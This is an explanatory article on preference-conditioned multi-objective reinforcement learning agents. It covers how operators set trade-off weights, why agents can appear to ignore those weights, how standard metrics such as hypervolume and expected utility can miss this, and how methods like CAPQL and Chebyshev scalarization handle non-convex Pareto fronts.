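# How preference-conditioned agents fail to honor the preference they are given

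## What it means to give an agent a preference

A preference-conditioned agent is an AI system trained once on several objectives together, which then takes an instruction at run time about how much each objective should count. For example, if an operator gives a simulated walking robot weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving energy, the robot should walk briskly without wasting too much effort. If the operator later enters 0.2 and 0.8, the same robot should walk more economically, with no further training. Similarly, *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes a virtual assistant that should give detailed answers when only accuracy matters, as in a weather report, and brief ones when the user needs turn-by-turn directions.

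The common alternative is for an engineer to combine all the objectives into one score, train the agent, and adjust the score until the behavior looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this makes the engineer guess at a trade-off that someone else should decide, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. The process also tests only a few of the possible trade-offs and must be repeated whenever the preference changes. A conditioned agent should avoid these problems, provided its behavior follows the preference it is given.

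### Returns, preference vectors and the Pareto front

Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. The formal model has states, actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With several objectives, the reward after each action is a list of numbers, one per objective, instead of a single number, and the rest of the model stays the same. The return is the discounted sum of these lists over an episode, or one run of the task. It is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and is also a list with one entry per objective. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a policy's value is the average return it earns.

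A list of returns, one per objective, doesn't give a full ranking of policies the way a single number does, because one policy may be faster and another may use fewer resources. Without knowing anyone's preference, we can still say that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable returns that no other achievable return dominates.

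To choose among them the agent needs a preference vector, written w: a list of non-negative numbers, the preference weights, that sum to 1. Linear scalarization multiplies each entry of the return by its preference weight and adds the results. Suppose the robot has three gaits, with these invented returns:

| Gait | Speed | Energy saving | Total at w = (0.7, 0.3) | Total at w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
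| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Stroll | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Jog | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The sprint has the highest weighted sum at (0.7, 0.3) and the stroll at (0.5, 0.5). The two tie when the speed weight is 7/11, or about 0.64. All three gaits lie on the Pareto front because none of them beats another on both objectives. A stumbling gait with returns of 5 and 1 would lie off it. But the jog does not have the highest weighted sum at any possible w, so it is one of the trade-offs that a weighted sum never selects.

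Linear scalarization is popular partly because an ordinary single-reward algorithm can maximize the weighted total. This works because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same total as adding first and weighting afterwards. Hayes and colleagues point out that non-linear ways of combining objectives don't have this property.

Hayes and colleagues define a preference weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total, so it depends on the units and is not a share of the outcome, though it is easy to misread as one. In Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D*, a standard test environment, a simulated walker earns one reward for forward velocity and another for control cost, a penalty on its actions. Weights of 1.0 and 0.001 recover the original single-reward task. In Farama Foundation's *MO-HalfCheetah*, another standard environment with the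 same two objectives but a different running robot, the corresponding weights are 1.0 and 0.1. An operator who entered 0.7 and 0.3 for the walker, on the raw rewards, would make control cost count more than 400 times as heavily relative to speed as it does in the original task. A robot that then hardly moved might be following those weights correctly. Even with sensible units, outcomes need not scale with weights. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, doubling the weight on a power plant's output does not in general double the output.

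### Three ways for a preference to enter a system

The most direct way to give an agent a preference is to make the preference vector w an input to its policy network. The network takes w and the state s and produces a probability for each action a, written π(a | s, w). This is called a preference-conditioned policy. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which one network has to cover every trade-off, with methods that learn a set of policies that together approximate the Pareto front.

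Training usually starts each episode by drawing a w at random. The policy takes w as input, and the learning algorithm scores it by the sum of its returns on each objective, weighted by w. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe a version in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the future return separately for each objective. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute an advantage for each objective, which measures how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average in that state. It multiplies the advantages by the preference weights, adds them, and makes the action more likely if the sum is positive. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain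 in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the critic also needs w as an input, because the policy visits different states and earns different returns under different preferences.

A language model can also be a preference-conditioned policy. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the preference vector in front of the user's prompt, as a label for each reward followed by its weight. Its training objective includes the weighted sum but adds a penalty when the model's average rewards stray too far from the preference vector, so 0.7 and 0.3 become a target for the outcome. The jog has the lowest weighted sum of the three gaits, even though its returns of 7 and 3 are in exactly the requested proportions. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same robot had obeyed because they read w differently.

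Another way to give an agent a preference is to put attribute scores in the prompt. In *SteerLM* (2023), a method from NVIDIA, Dong, Wang and colleagues first train an attribute predictor on human ratings to score responses from 0 to 9 on attributes such as quality, toxicity and humor. The predictor then labels large collections of conversations, and the developers fine-tune a language model to reproduce each response given the prompt and the response's scores. They then sample new responses from that model with quality set to 9, have the predictor score them, and fine-tune once more on the results. At run time the user chooses the scores. These are target levels and need not sum to a fixed total. A game designer, for example, may want a character with high toxicity, which a model trained only to maximize its reward would avoid. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies the same procedure to attributes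 such as correctness and coherence. The fine-tuning teaches the model which text tends to accompany which scores, but according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original method does not explicitly enforce that responses have the requested scores.

Parameter interpolation uses the preference only after training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts from one pre-trained network, fine-tunes a separate copy for each reward, and then averages the copies' parameters in proportions that sum to 1. In one example, a simulated humanoid, one copy learns from a reward for velocity alone, and a more cautious copy learns from velocity minus a penalty on the squared actions. To mix them in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, the method multiplies each parameter of the first copy by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the second by 0.3, then adds the two. The user can set the proportions equal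 to the preference vector w, or try several mixtures and keep whichever scores best on held-out examples. The method relies on the empirical finding that networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point usually still work when averaged.

### Four situations that look like disobedience

Suppose the operator raises the speed weight from 0.7 to 0.9 and the robot's gait does not change. With the three gaits above, this is correct because the sprint has the highest total at both settings, though it may look as if the robot ignored the new weight. A mismatch between what a user expects and what an agent does can arise in at least four situations, which have different causes and need different fixes.

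An agent may behave the same or nearly the same under different preference vectors even where it should not, a condition known as preference collapse. Ambadkar and colleagues describe policies that settle on a safe average behavior whatever the preference. The usual training method gives an agent only a weak incentive to use its preference input. If training draws every speed weight between 0 and 1 equally often, a robot that always strolls earns a weighted return of 7.5 on average, while one that always picks the best gait earns about 8.2. Ignoring the preference therefore gives up only 9 percent of the attainable reward. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute collapse to learning signals from conflicting objectives canceling during training. They propose changing how training combines those signals and adding a penalty that discourages identical behavior across preferences. De las Heras Molins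 and colleagues warn that an agent that ignores its preference input can still do well on the field's standard metrics, so they propose separate measures of controllability, the degree to which a change in w changes behavior in the requested direction.

In other cases the input has an effect, but the behavior changes in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. The right direction is clear with two objectives, such as speed and energy use. An agent that maximizes their weighted sum exactly should never slow down when the weight on speed rises, because a slower gait that used less energy and won at the higher speed weight would have won by even more at the lower one. The right amount is less clear, since a preference weight does not specify a speed. It is clearer when the user requests a definite change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025)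 studies requests to rewrite a text and separates two errors. Miscalibration is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects are changes the user did not request. If a user asks for a text that is harder to read and the model makes it only slightly harder but twice as long, the small increase in difficulty is miscalibration and the extra length is a side effect. An agent with these faults already responds to its input, so forcing it to respond more strongly could make them worse. It needs to match its changes more closely to particular requests.

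Sometimes no available behavior matches the request. The robot may have no gait between a sprint and a stroll, or it may have the jog but no w that selects it. Attribute scores also allow impossible requests, since a user can enter a combination that no answer could satisfy. Chang and colleagues assume that each request is feasible, which is reasonable for testing a model, but users can't count on it. Further training of the same kind will not help. Either the agent needs new behaviors or the user needs another way to state the request. A fix for preference collapse can even do harm here. The penalty that Ambadkar and colleagues use applies whenever two nearby preference vectors lead to identical action probabilities. For the robot above, the sprint is the best gait at every speed weight from 0.64 to 1, so the penalty would push the policy away from the best gait across that whole range.

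Finally, the agent may respond correctly to a measure that differs from what the user meant. The objectives in language models are usually learned scores, which come from a reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgments) or an attribute predictor like the one in SteerLM. If the predictor gives high helpfulness scores to long answers, a model asked for maximum helpfulness will write long answers, as it was trained to do. Rame and colleagues call the gap between the reward used in training and the user's actual reward "reward misspecification". It can also arise without a learned score. For example, a penalty on squared actions is only a proxy for the energy a robot draws from its battery. Making the agent more responsive to w would only make it follow the faulty score more closely, so the measure itself needs correcting. A bad evaluator can also make a model appear to ignore a preference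 it has followed, so Chang and colleagues scored their rewritten texts with fixed rules, such as a word count and a standard formula for reading difficulty.

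## How to tell whether an agent follows its preference

Most papers on preference-conditioned agents do not directly measure whether the agent follows the preference vector w it is given. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, these papers usually report metrics from multi-objective optimization, which measure the quality of a set of solutions. Several of these metrics use only the returns an agent earned during a test and ignore which preference vector led to each return. An agent that ignores w, or acts contrary to it, can therefore score well.

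### Four standard metrics

Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that the agent's returns dominate, measured from a reference point that the evaluator chooses. With two objectives, it is an area. The walking robot from the previous section has returns of 10 for speed and 2 for energy saving when it sprints, and 6 and 9 when it strolls. If the reference point is zero, the stroll covers an area of 6 × 9 = 54. The sprint extends 4 units further on speed and has a height of 2, so it adds 4 × 2 = 8, for a total of 62. A robot that always strolls gets 54, or 87 percent of that total. A robot with its preference input reversed, which strolls when the operator wants speed and sprints when the operator wants to save energy, gets the full 62 because it earns the same two returns as a robot that follows its preference.

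Hypervolume's one strength is that a set of returns that completely dominates another always scores higher. But the choice of reference point can change relative scores considerably. Moving it to 5 for speed and 1 for energy saving lowers the always-strolling robot from 87 to 67 percent of the score of a robot that uses both gaits. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that hypervolume favors the central region of objective space, so an agent that always compromises tends to score well.

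Sparsity measures the gaps between neighboring returns. The evaluator sorts the returns for each objective, squares the difference between each one and the next, adds up the squares over all objectives, and divides by the number of gaps per objective. Lower is considered better because a dense set gives the user finer choices. The sprint and the stroll have a sparsity of 4² + 7² = 65. A robot that always strolls, with tiny variations between episodes, has a sparsity near zero, which is close to the best possible score.

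Expected utility is the average weighted return over many preference vectors, and papers compute it in two ways. In the version that Hayes and colleagues describe, the evaluator finds the highest weighted return in the agent's whole set for each preference vector w, then averages these maxima. They prefer expected utility to hypervolume because it measures what a user would get out of the solutions. Taking the maximum makes sense for a collection of separate policies, since the user can pick the best one. But a preference-conditioned agent produces only one behavior for each w, and the maximum can include a return that the agent earned under a different preference vector. The robot with the reversed input therefore gets the same expected utility as one that follows w perfectly.

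The other version averages the weighted return that the agent actually delivers when it receives each w. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines expected utility this way, as does *BEAVER* (2025), a benchmark for multi-objective agents. This version detects the reversed robot, whose score falls from 8.2 to 5.3, but it is much worse at detecting a robot that always strolls, which scores 7.5.

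Cosine similarity compares the direction of the return with the direction of w. It is the weighted sum w·v divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it equals 1 when the returns are in the same proportions as the preference weights. It usefully compares each return with its own w. However, a fairly balanced return never points very far from any w, so an agent that always delivers one can score well. The cosine also doesn't show which side of w the return falls on, so it cannot show whether the robot was too fast or too slow. It also ignores how large the returns are. At w = (0.7, 0.3), a robot that barely moves and earns 0.07 and 0.03 scores 1, while the sprint, which has the highest weighted sum, scores 0.98.

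The table compares four invented robots, using speed weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last robot ignores w but has learned a better gait than the others, and its return is 9 on both objectives.

| Robot | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility, best in set | Expected utility, delivered | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows w | 62 | 65 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.96 |
| Reverses w | 62 | 65 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 0.64 |
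| Always strolls | 54 | about 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.86 |
| Always uses the better gait | 81 | about 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.88 |

The robot with the better gait does better than the one that follows w on every metric except cosine similarity. Its higher expected utility correctly reflects that an operator would be better off with this robot at any speed weight below 0.875, but that utility is no evidence that the preference input works.

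### An experiment with agents that cannot see w

De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue that any measure of controllability should distinguish an agent that receives w from two agents that don't. The agent that receives w used the multi-objective version of PPO from the previous section. One of the other two was trained in the same way but never received w, and the other used ordinary PPO, which maximizes a single fixed reward.

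The agents played three games. In Tetris, they earn rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid and earn rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes, with a penalty for dying. MOBA is a simplified online battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Agents earn rewards for gaining experience points and destroying towers, with a penalty for dying.

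The researchers trained 30 agents of each type in each game, with different random seeds, and kept the best runs, judged by game performance and return at equal weights. They tested the conditioned agent on 30 evenly spaced preference vectors, averaging its returns over a batch of episodes for each. To measure expected utility, they used the version that takes the maximum. The table gives sparsity in thousandths.

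| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| | Multi-objective, without w | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, with w | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| | Multi-objective, without w | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, with w | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
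| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, without w | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, with w | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

In MOBA, ordinary PPO has more than three times the hypervolume of the conditioned agent and a clearly higher expected utility, even though it cannot respond to w. It also leads on both metrics in Snake. The conditioned agent leads on both only in Tetris, the only game where the researchers tuned the training settings for it. On cosine similarity, the conditioned agent does slightly better in MOBA and Tetris and ties in Snake. It has the worst sparsity score in every game.

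The agents in the comparison with ordinary PPO differ in how well they play, though, as well as in whether they receive w. A fairer comparison is with the agent trained in the same way but without w. The conditioned agent has higher hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity than that agent in all three games, although in MOBA the gaps in hypervolume and expected utility are too small to mean much, especially among selected runs. So the standard metrics can rank the agents correctly when the rest of the training matches, but a stronger player with no preference input can easily outscore a controllable one.

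PPO's result in MOBA also suggests that the game may be a poor one for testing controllability. The researchers rescaled all returns to run from 0 to 1 and placed the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values. If that means −0.1 on each objective, the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO reached 1.330, so it must have come close, on all three objectives at once, to the best return that any agent achieved. PPO would then serve a user better at practically any w. If one policy really is best on every objective, a perfect agent should play the same way whatever the preference.

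### Measuring controllability by rank

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), calculated separately for each objective, as a direct measure. The evaluator ranks the preference vectors by their weight on that objective, ranks the agent's returns on it, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if a higher weight always comes with a higher return, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if there is no relation. ρ is undefined for an agent whose returns do not vary, and the researchers leave it out.

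The conditioned agent had these correlations. The reward column gives the size of each reward before weighting.

| Game | Objective | Reward | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | up to 1, times the number of lines | 0.874 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.01 | 0.695 |
| Snake | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.160 |
| | Eating corpses | 0.01 | −0.655 |
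| | Dying | −1 | 0.959 |
| MOBA | Dying | −1 | 0.520 |
| | Gaining experience | 0.00169 | 0.737 |
| | Destroying a tower | 4.53 | 0.056 |

All of these differ from zero at p < 0.001 except food in Snake and towers in MOBA. The Tetris agent responds to all three weights. The Snake agent reliably avoids death when asked to, but it eats fewer corpses the more the preference vector favors eating them. None of the standard metrics reveals this. The p-values describe the 30 preference vectors, not the 30 training runs, so they don't show whether another agent trained the same way would behave similarly.

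Rank correlation depends only on order, so a robot whose speed rises from 6.00 to 6.01 as the speed weight goes from 0 to 1 can get a perfect score. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) therefore also measures preference-reward responsiveness, the slope of the return against the preference weight. An agent can also get a high correlation by playing worse on any objective with a low weight, without gaining anything on the others. The return then rises with the weight just as it does when there is a real trade-off. This might partly explain the correlation of 0.737 for experience in MOBA, since PPO did well on all three objectives together. A high correlation is more convincing when the delivered expected utility is also high.

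### What a perfect agent would show

To judge a correlation below 1, it helps to know what a perfect agent would score. Suppose an agent always maximizes the weighted sum exactly. It earns the return v when given w, and v′ when given w′. Since v is the best available return for w, we have w·v ≥ w·v′. Since v′ is the best for w′, we also have w′·v′ ≥ w′·v. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

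(w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0.

In words, if we multiply the change in each preference weight by the change in that objective's return and add the results, the total cannot be negative. With three or more objectives, one return can still fall while its own weight rises, provided the other terms offset the negative product.

A perfect agent never earns less on an objective when only that objective's weight rises and the other weights keep their ratios to one another. To see why, let the weight rise from α to α′. The other objectives then behave like one combined objective with weight 1 − α, whose return is their average weighted by those fixed ratios. Let Δ be the change in the return on the objective whose weight rose, and Δₘ the change in the combined return. The inequality becomes (α′ − α)(Δ − Δₘ) ≥ 0, so Δ must be at least as large as Δₘ. If Δ were negative, Δₘ would be negative too, and v′ would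 be worse than v on both counts. The agent should then have kept v when given w′, which contradicts the assumption that v′ was the best choice.

Huang and colleagues use this kind of sweep to test simulated humanoids with five style objectives, including energy use, arm swing and smoothness. They raise one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the ratios among the other four fixed. Their measure, Rank Accuracy, is the share of pairs of points on the sweep where the higher weight gave a strictly higher return. The humanoids also have a walking task with a fixed weight, a case the proof does not cover. Raising one style weight lowers the other four, so a perfect agent might give up a little of every style, including the favored one, to walk better.

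Even where the proof applies, a perfect agent may score below 1, because the best behavior may be the same at several settings. Suppose the walking robot receives speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A perfect agent might move at one slow speed for the first three and one fast speed for the last two. Only 6 of the 10 pairs would show a strict increase, so its Rank Accuracy would be 0.6 and its ρ would be 0.87. If small random variations break the ties, about half of the remaining pairs will be in the right order by chance, and Rank Accuracy will rise to about 0.8. A score of 0.8 might therefore mean either that the agent makes mistakes or that it correctly behaves the same way over part of the range. A plot of return against weight usually shows which explanation is right.

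### Reading correlations over a grid

De las Heras Molins and colleagues did not sweep one weight at a time. Their 30 preference vectors form a grid over all three weights, so the ratio between the other two weights changes along with the weight being studied. This can make a perfect agent look worse than it is. Suppose a snake has just two ways to play, with these invented returns:

| Behavior | Food | Corpses | Survival | Total at w = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | Total at w = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
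|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 10 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The perfect snake forages at the first preference vector and hides at the second. Its corpse return falls from 5 to 1, even though the corpse weight triples from 0.1 to 0.3. Hiding is still the right choice, because the survival weight also triples and the choice between foraging and hiding affects the survival return more than the corpse return. Comparisons like this lower the correlation, so a ρ of 0.7 for an objective in Tetris may not mean that the agent has failed to follow its preference.

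Still, these effects can't easily explain a strongly negative value. If preference vectors are spread evenly over all the possibilities, those with a corpse weight of 0.1 have the same mix of food-to-survival ratios as those with a weight of 0.5. For each ratio, a perfect agent's corpse return is at least as high at 0.5 as at 0.1, so the group average is too. The same argument works for ranks. A perfect agent's correlation over an even spread can therefore be well below 1 but cannot be negative. A grid of 30 vectors only approximates an even spread, so the value might fall slightly below zero in unlucky cases, but −0.655 is far lower than that.

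The reversed response in Snake therefore needs another explanation. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the rewards, and the reward sizes in the table support this. The reward for eating a corpse is a tenth of the reward for eating food and a hundredth of the penalty for dying. Even at weights of 0.1 for food, 0.8 for corpses and 0.1 for dying, eating a corpse adds 0.008 to the weighted reward, eating food adds 0.01 and dying subtracts 0.1. The agent loses very little by neglecting corpses, so training does little to correct it. A high corpse weight also leaves less weight for avoiding death, and a snake that dies early eats fewer corpses. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, rescaling the rewards so that each has a similar effect should help more than making the agent respond more strongly to w.

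The proof also assumes that the same returns are available at every w, which may not be true in Snake. All the snakes compete for the same food and corpses, and each batch of test episodes used a single preference vector. Changing w therefore probably also changed how a snake's rivals played and how many corpses were on the grid. In that case, even a snake that responds perfectly to its rivals could earn less from corpses as the corpse weight rises. Of the three games, only Tetris fits the proof well, because it has a single player, while Snake and MOBA have several agents.

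### GraphAllocBench and its ordering score

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, also uses rank correlation, in an ordering score meant to show whether the agent follows w. The agent acts as a city planner who divides resources such as water and labor among competing demands. Each objective depends on how much the city produces for those demands, and the problems range from smooth trade-offs to objectives with sudden jumps. The benchmark also reports hypervolume and the proportion of the agent's solutions that none of its other solutions dominates.

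To compute the ordering score, the evaluator sweeps the weight on each objective and calculates Spearman's ρ between the weights and the returns. The evaluator then rescales ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, and averages the result over all the sweeps. An agent whose returns vary at random gets about 0.5, so a score slightly above that is only weak evidence that the agent follows its preference.

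Jiang and colleagues found that the ordering score can move in the opposite direction from hypervolume. In one of their largest problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, a plain neural network had a hypervolume of 7.9 million and an ordering score of 0.82. A network built to process graphs, which learns which parts of the graph to attend to, had a hypervolume of 33.7 million but an ordering score of only 0.54. These scores correspond to average correlations of 0.64 and 0.08. The graph network found far better solutions overall, but there was almost no relation between what a user asked for and what it delivered. In a smaller problem, two training methods had nearly equal hypervolumes, 0.92 and 0.90 of the ideal, but ordering scores of 0.65 and 0.92. These figures are averages over five training runs, and Jiang and colleagues caution that individual comparisons in the main set of problems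 show trends, not firm rankings.

A policy that ignores w completely can get a perfect ordering score, which is a serious flaw in the metric. The benchmark runs each policy without randomness, so such a policy can produce the same return throughout a sweep. ρ is then undefined, and the benchmark's algorithm assigns a score of 1. The policy would also get a perfect proportion of non-dominated solutions, since identical solutions cannot dominate one another. Only hypervolume could still expose the problem, but a policy that always makes the same good compromise can have a high hypervolume.

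Giving credit to a flat sweep can be reasonable, because one behavior may be best over the whole range. But preference collapse gets the same score, and an agent that responds to only some of its objectives may also get an inflated average. De las Heras Molins and colleagues leave out the undefined correlations, which avoids giving a perfect score for no response. Evaluators can tell a justified lack of change from a failure to respond if they also report how many sweeps were flat and check whether a better behavior was available in them.

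## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot request

If an operator raised the speed weight from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the robot with three gaits would stroll at the lower settings, sprint at the higher ones and never jog, even if it maximized the weighted sum perfectly. Its speed would jump once instead of rising in the ten equal steps the operator might expect.

Suppose an agent has three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three lie on the Pareto front. With weights w = (a, 1 − a), their weighted sums are 10a, 4 and 10(1 − a). The middle policy always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more, because a and 1 − a cannot both be below 0.5. A perfect agent therefore picks (0, 10) when a is below 0.5 and (10, 0) when it is above, and it never picks (4, 4).

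If the middle policy earns (6, 6) instead, it wins when 10a and 10(1 − a) are both below 6, so when a is between 0.4 and 0.6. The full range of a then yields only three behaviors, and the two extreme policies are optimal for 80 percent of it.

On a graph of the returns, the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5). Some w selects the policy at (6, 6) because it lies beyond that line, but no w selects the policy at (4, 4), which lies inside it. A front that dents inward, as it does at (4, 4), is called non-convex.

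In *gTLO*, Dornheim (2022) measured the effect in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test with a non-convex front. A submarine earns a reward for the treasure it reaches and loses 1 for every step, and its ten treasures give ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs. Dornheim trained an agent on weighted sums with 100 evenly spaced preference vectors. In all ten training runs, the trained agent reached only the two extreme treasures. Poor learning was not the reason it missed the other eight, since no preference vector makes them optimal under a weighted sum. Dornheim found a similar gap in a simulation of deep drawing, which presses sheet metal into a cup. The agent had to trade even wall thickness against material use, and its solutions clustered near the two ends of the front.

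### Why randomizing does not remove the steps

An agent can fill the dent by acting at random. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), its average return is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of achievable average returns is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their proof covers discounted tasks that never end and have finitely many states and actions, and it requires that policies be allowed to choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state. Under these conditions, every return on the Pareto front has the highest weighted sum for some w.

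In practice, the agent's behavior still clusters at a few points. The achievable set in these tasks has flat sides and corners, and almost every w selects a corner. A point on a flat side has the highest weighted sum only when w is exactly perpendicular to that side, and then every point on the side ties. In the example with (6, 6), this happens at a = 0.6, where (10, 0), (6, 6) and all mixtures of the two score 6. The learning algorithm may return any of them, but after a tiny change in w it returns a corner. Lu and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favor deterministic policies, because at least one such policy is always optimal when there is only one reward. In their analysis, deterministic policies can reach the corners but not the points between them.

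Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states and two actions. Working out the returns from the first state gives three corners on the front:

| Corner | Selected when the first weight is |
|---|---|
| (4, 8.5) | below 0.17 |
| (6.5, 8) | 0.17 to 0.5 |
| (12.5, 2) | above 0.5 |

Equal weights fall exactly on a switching point, where two policies tie with a weighted sum of 7.25. A perfect agent given (0.5, 0.5) could therefore return either 8 or 2 on the second objective.

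### How reward scales move the switching points

The switching points also depend on the units of the rewards. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) gives an example with an energy-efficiency score between 0 and 1 and a latency score between 1 and 10, both of which the agent maximizes. One action scores (0.9, 1) and another (0.1, 10). At w = (0.9, 0.1), which seems to favor efficiency strongly, the weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the agent chooses the second action. It switches to the first only when the efficiency weight exceeds 0.918. Dividing the latency score by 10 lowers the switching point to 0.53.

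Multiplying the second objective's rewards by ten multiplies the ratio a/(1 − a) at every switching point by ten. For the policies with returns of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), this moves the range of a that selects the middle one from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.87–0.94. An operator who tries weights in steps of 0.1 would then find it only at 0.9. Rescaling can widen or narrow such a range, but it cannot make (4, 4) win, because changing the units does not remove the dent in the front.

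### CAPQL and its reward for randomness

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. At each step it adds α times the policy's entropy to every objective's reward. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and is zero when the policy always takes the same one. The extra term rounds off the flat sides of the front, so each w has exactly one best return. Lu and colleagues prove that this return changes continuously with w. This also makes the critic easier to train, since it no longer has to learn a function with sudden jumps.

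Suppose the agent makes a single choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10). With the entropy term, it picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(20a − 10)/α)). At α = 1, its average return on the first objective rises from 1.2 to 8.8 as that objective's weight a goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so the response is continuous but steep. At α = 5, the response is much more gradual, but the agent picks the second option 12 percent of the time even when the first objective has all the weight. If there were also a useless option with returns of (0, 0), the agent at α = 5 would pick it about 16 percent of the time at equal weights.

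The preference vector therefore no longer describes the whole goal, because the agent also gives up some reward for variety. Lu and colleagues saw this loss in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Raising α made training faster and more stable, but at the largest value they tried, 0.8, the final weighted return began to fall. CAPQL did better than earlier weighted-sum methods on four simulated robots, but those tests used only preference vectors within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so they provide little evidence about extreme preferences.

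### Chebyshev scalarization

Another remedy replaces the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the agent's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point I. Each entry of I is at least as high as the best achievable return on that objective. If the agent's return on objective k is vₖ and the preference weight is wₖ, the quantity to minimize is the maximum over k of wₖ(Iₖ − vₖ).

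With an ideal point of (10, 10) and equal weights, (4, 4) has weighted shortfalls of 3 and 3, while (10, 0) has 0 and 5. Chebyshev scalarization therefore selects (4, 4), as it does for any a between 0.375 and 0.625. The agent has only three behaviors, so its response still changes in steps. The response becomes gradual only if the agent can produce intermediate returns, for example by randomizing.

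A smooth version gives each return the score

−τ log Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − vₖ)/τ),

which the agent maximizes. As τ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the Chebyshev choice. As *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, a very large τ brings back the weighted sum. The table shows the average return on the first objective for an agent that may randomize between (10, 0) and (0, 10), with the ideal point at (10, 10).

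| First weight | Weighted sum | Entropy term, α = 1 | Entropy term, α = 5 | Chebyshev | Smooth Chebyshev, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |

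In this simple case, Chebyshev scalarization gives the evenly spaced response an operator might expect. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves a weaker but more general result for the smooth version. In discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, each w with no zero entries has exactly one best return, which is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal return is the best one for some w. If every preference weight stays above a fixed minimum, the return changes by at most a constant times the change in w. This rules out jumps, but the constant may be large, so the response can still be steep. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the smooth score to agents that must obey safety constraints, and keeps every safe trade-off reachable.

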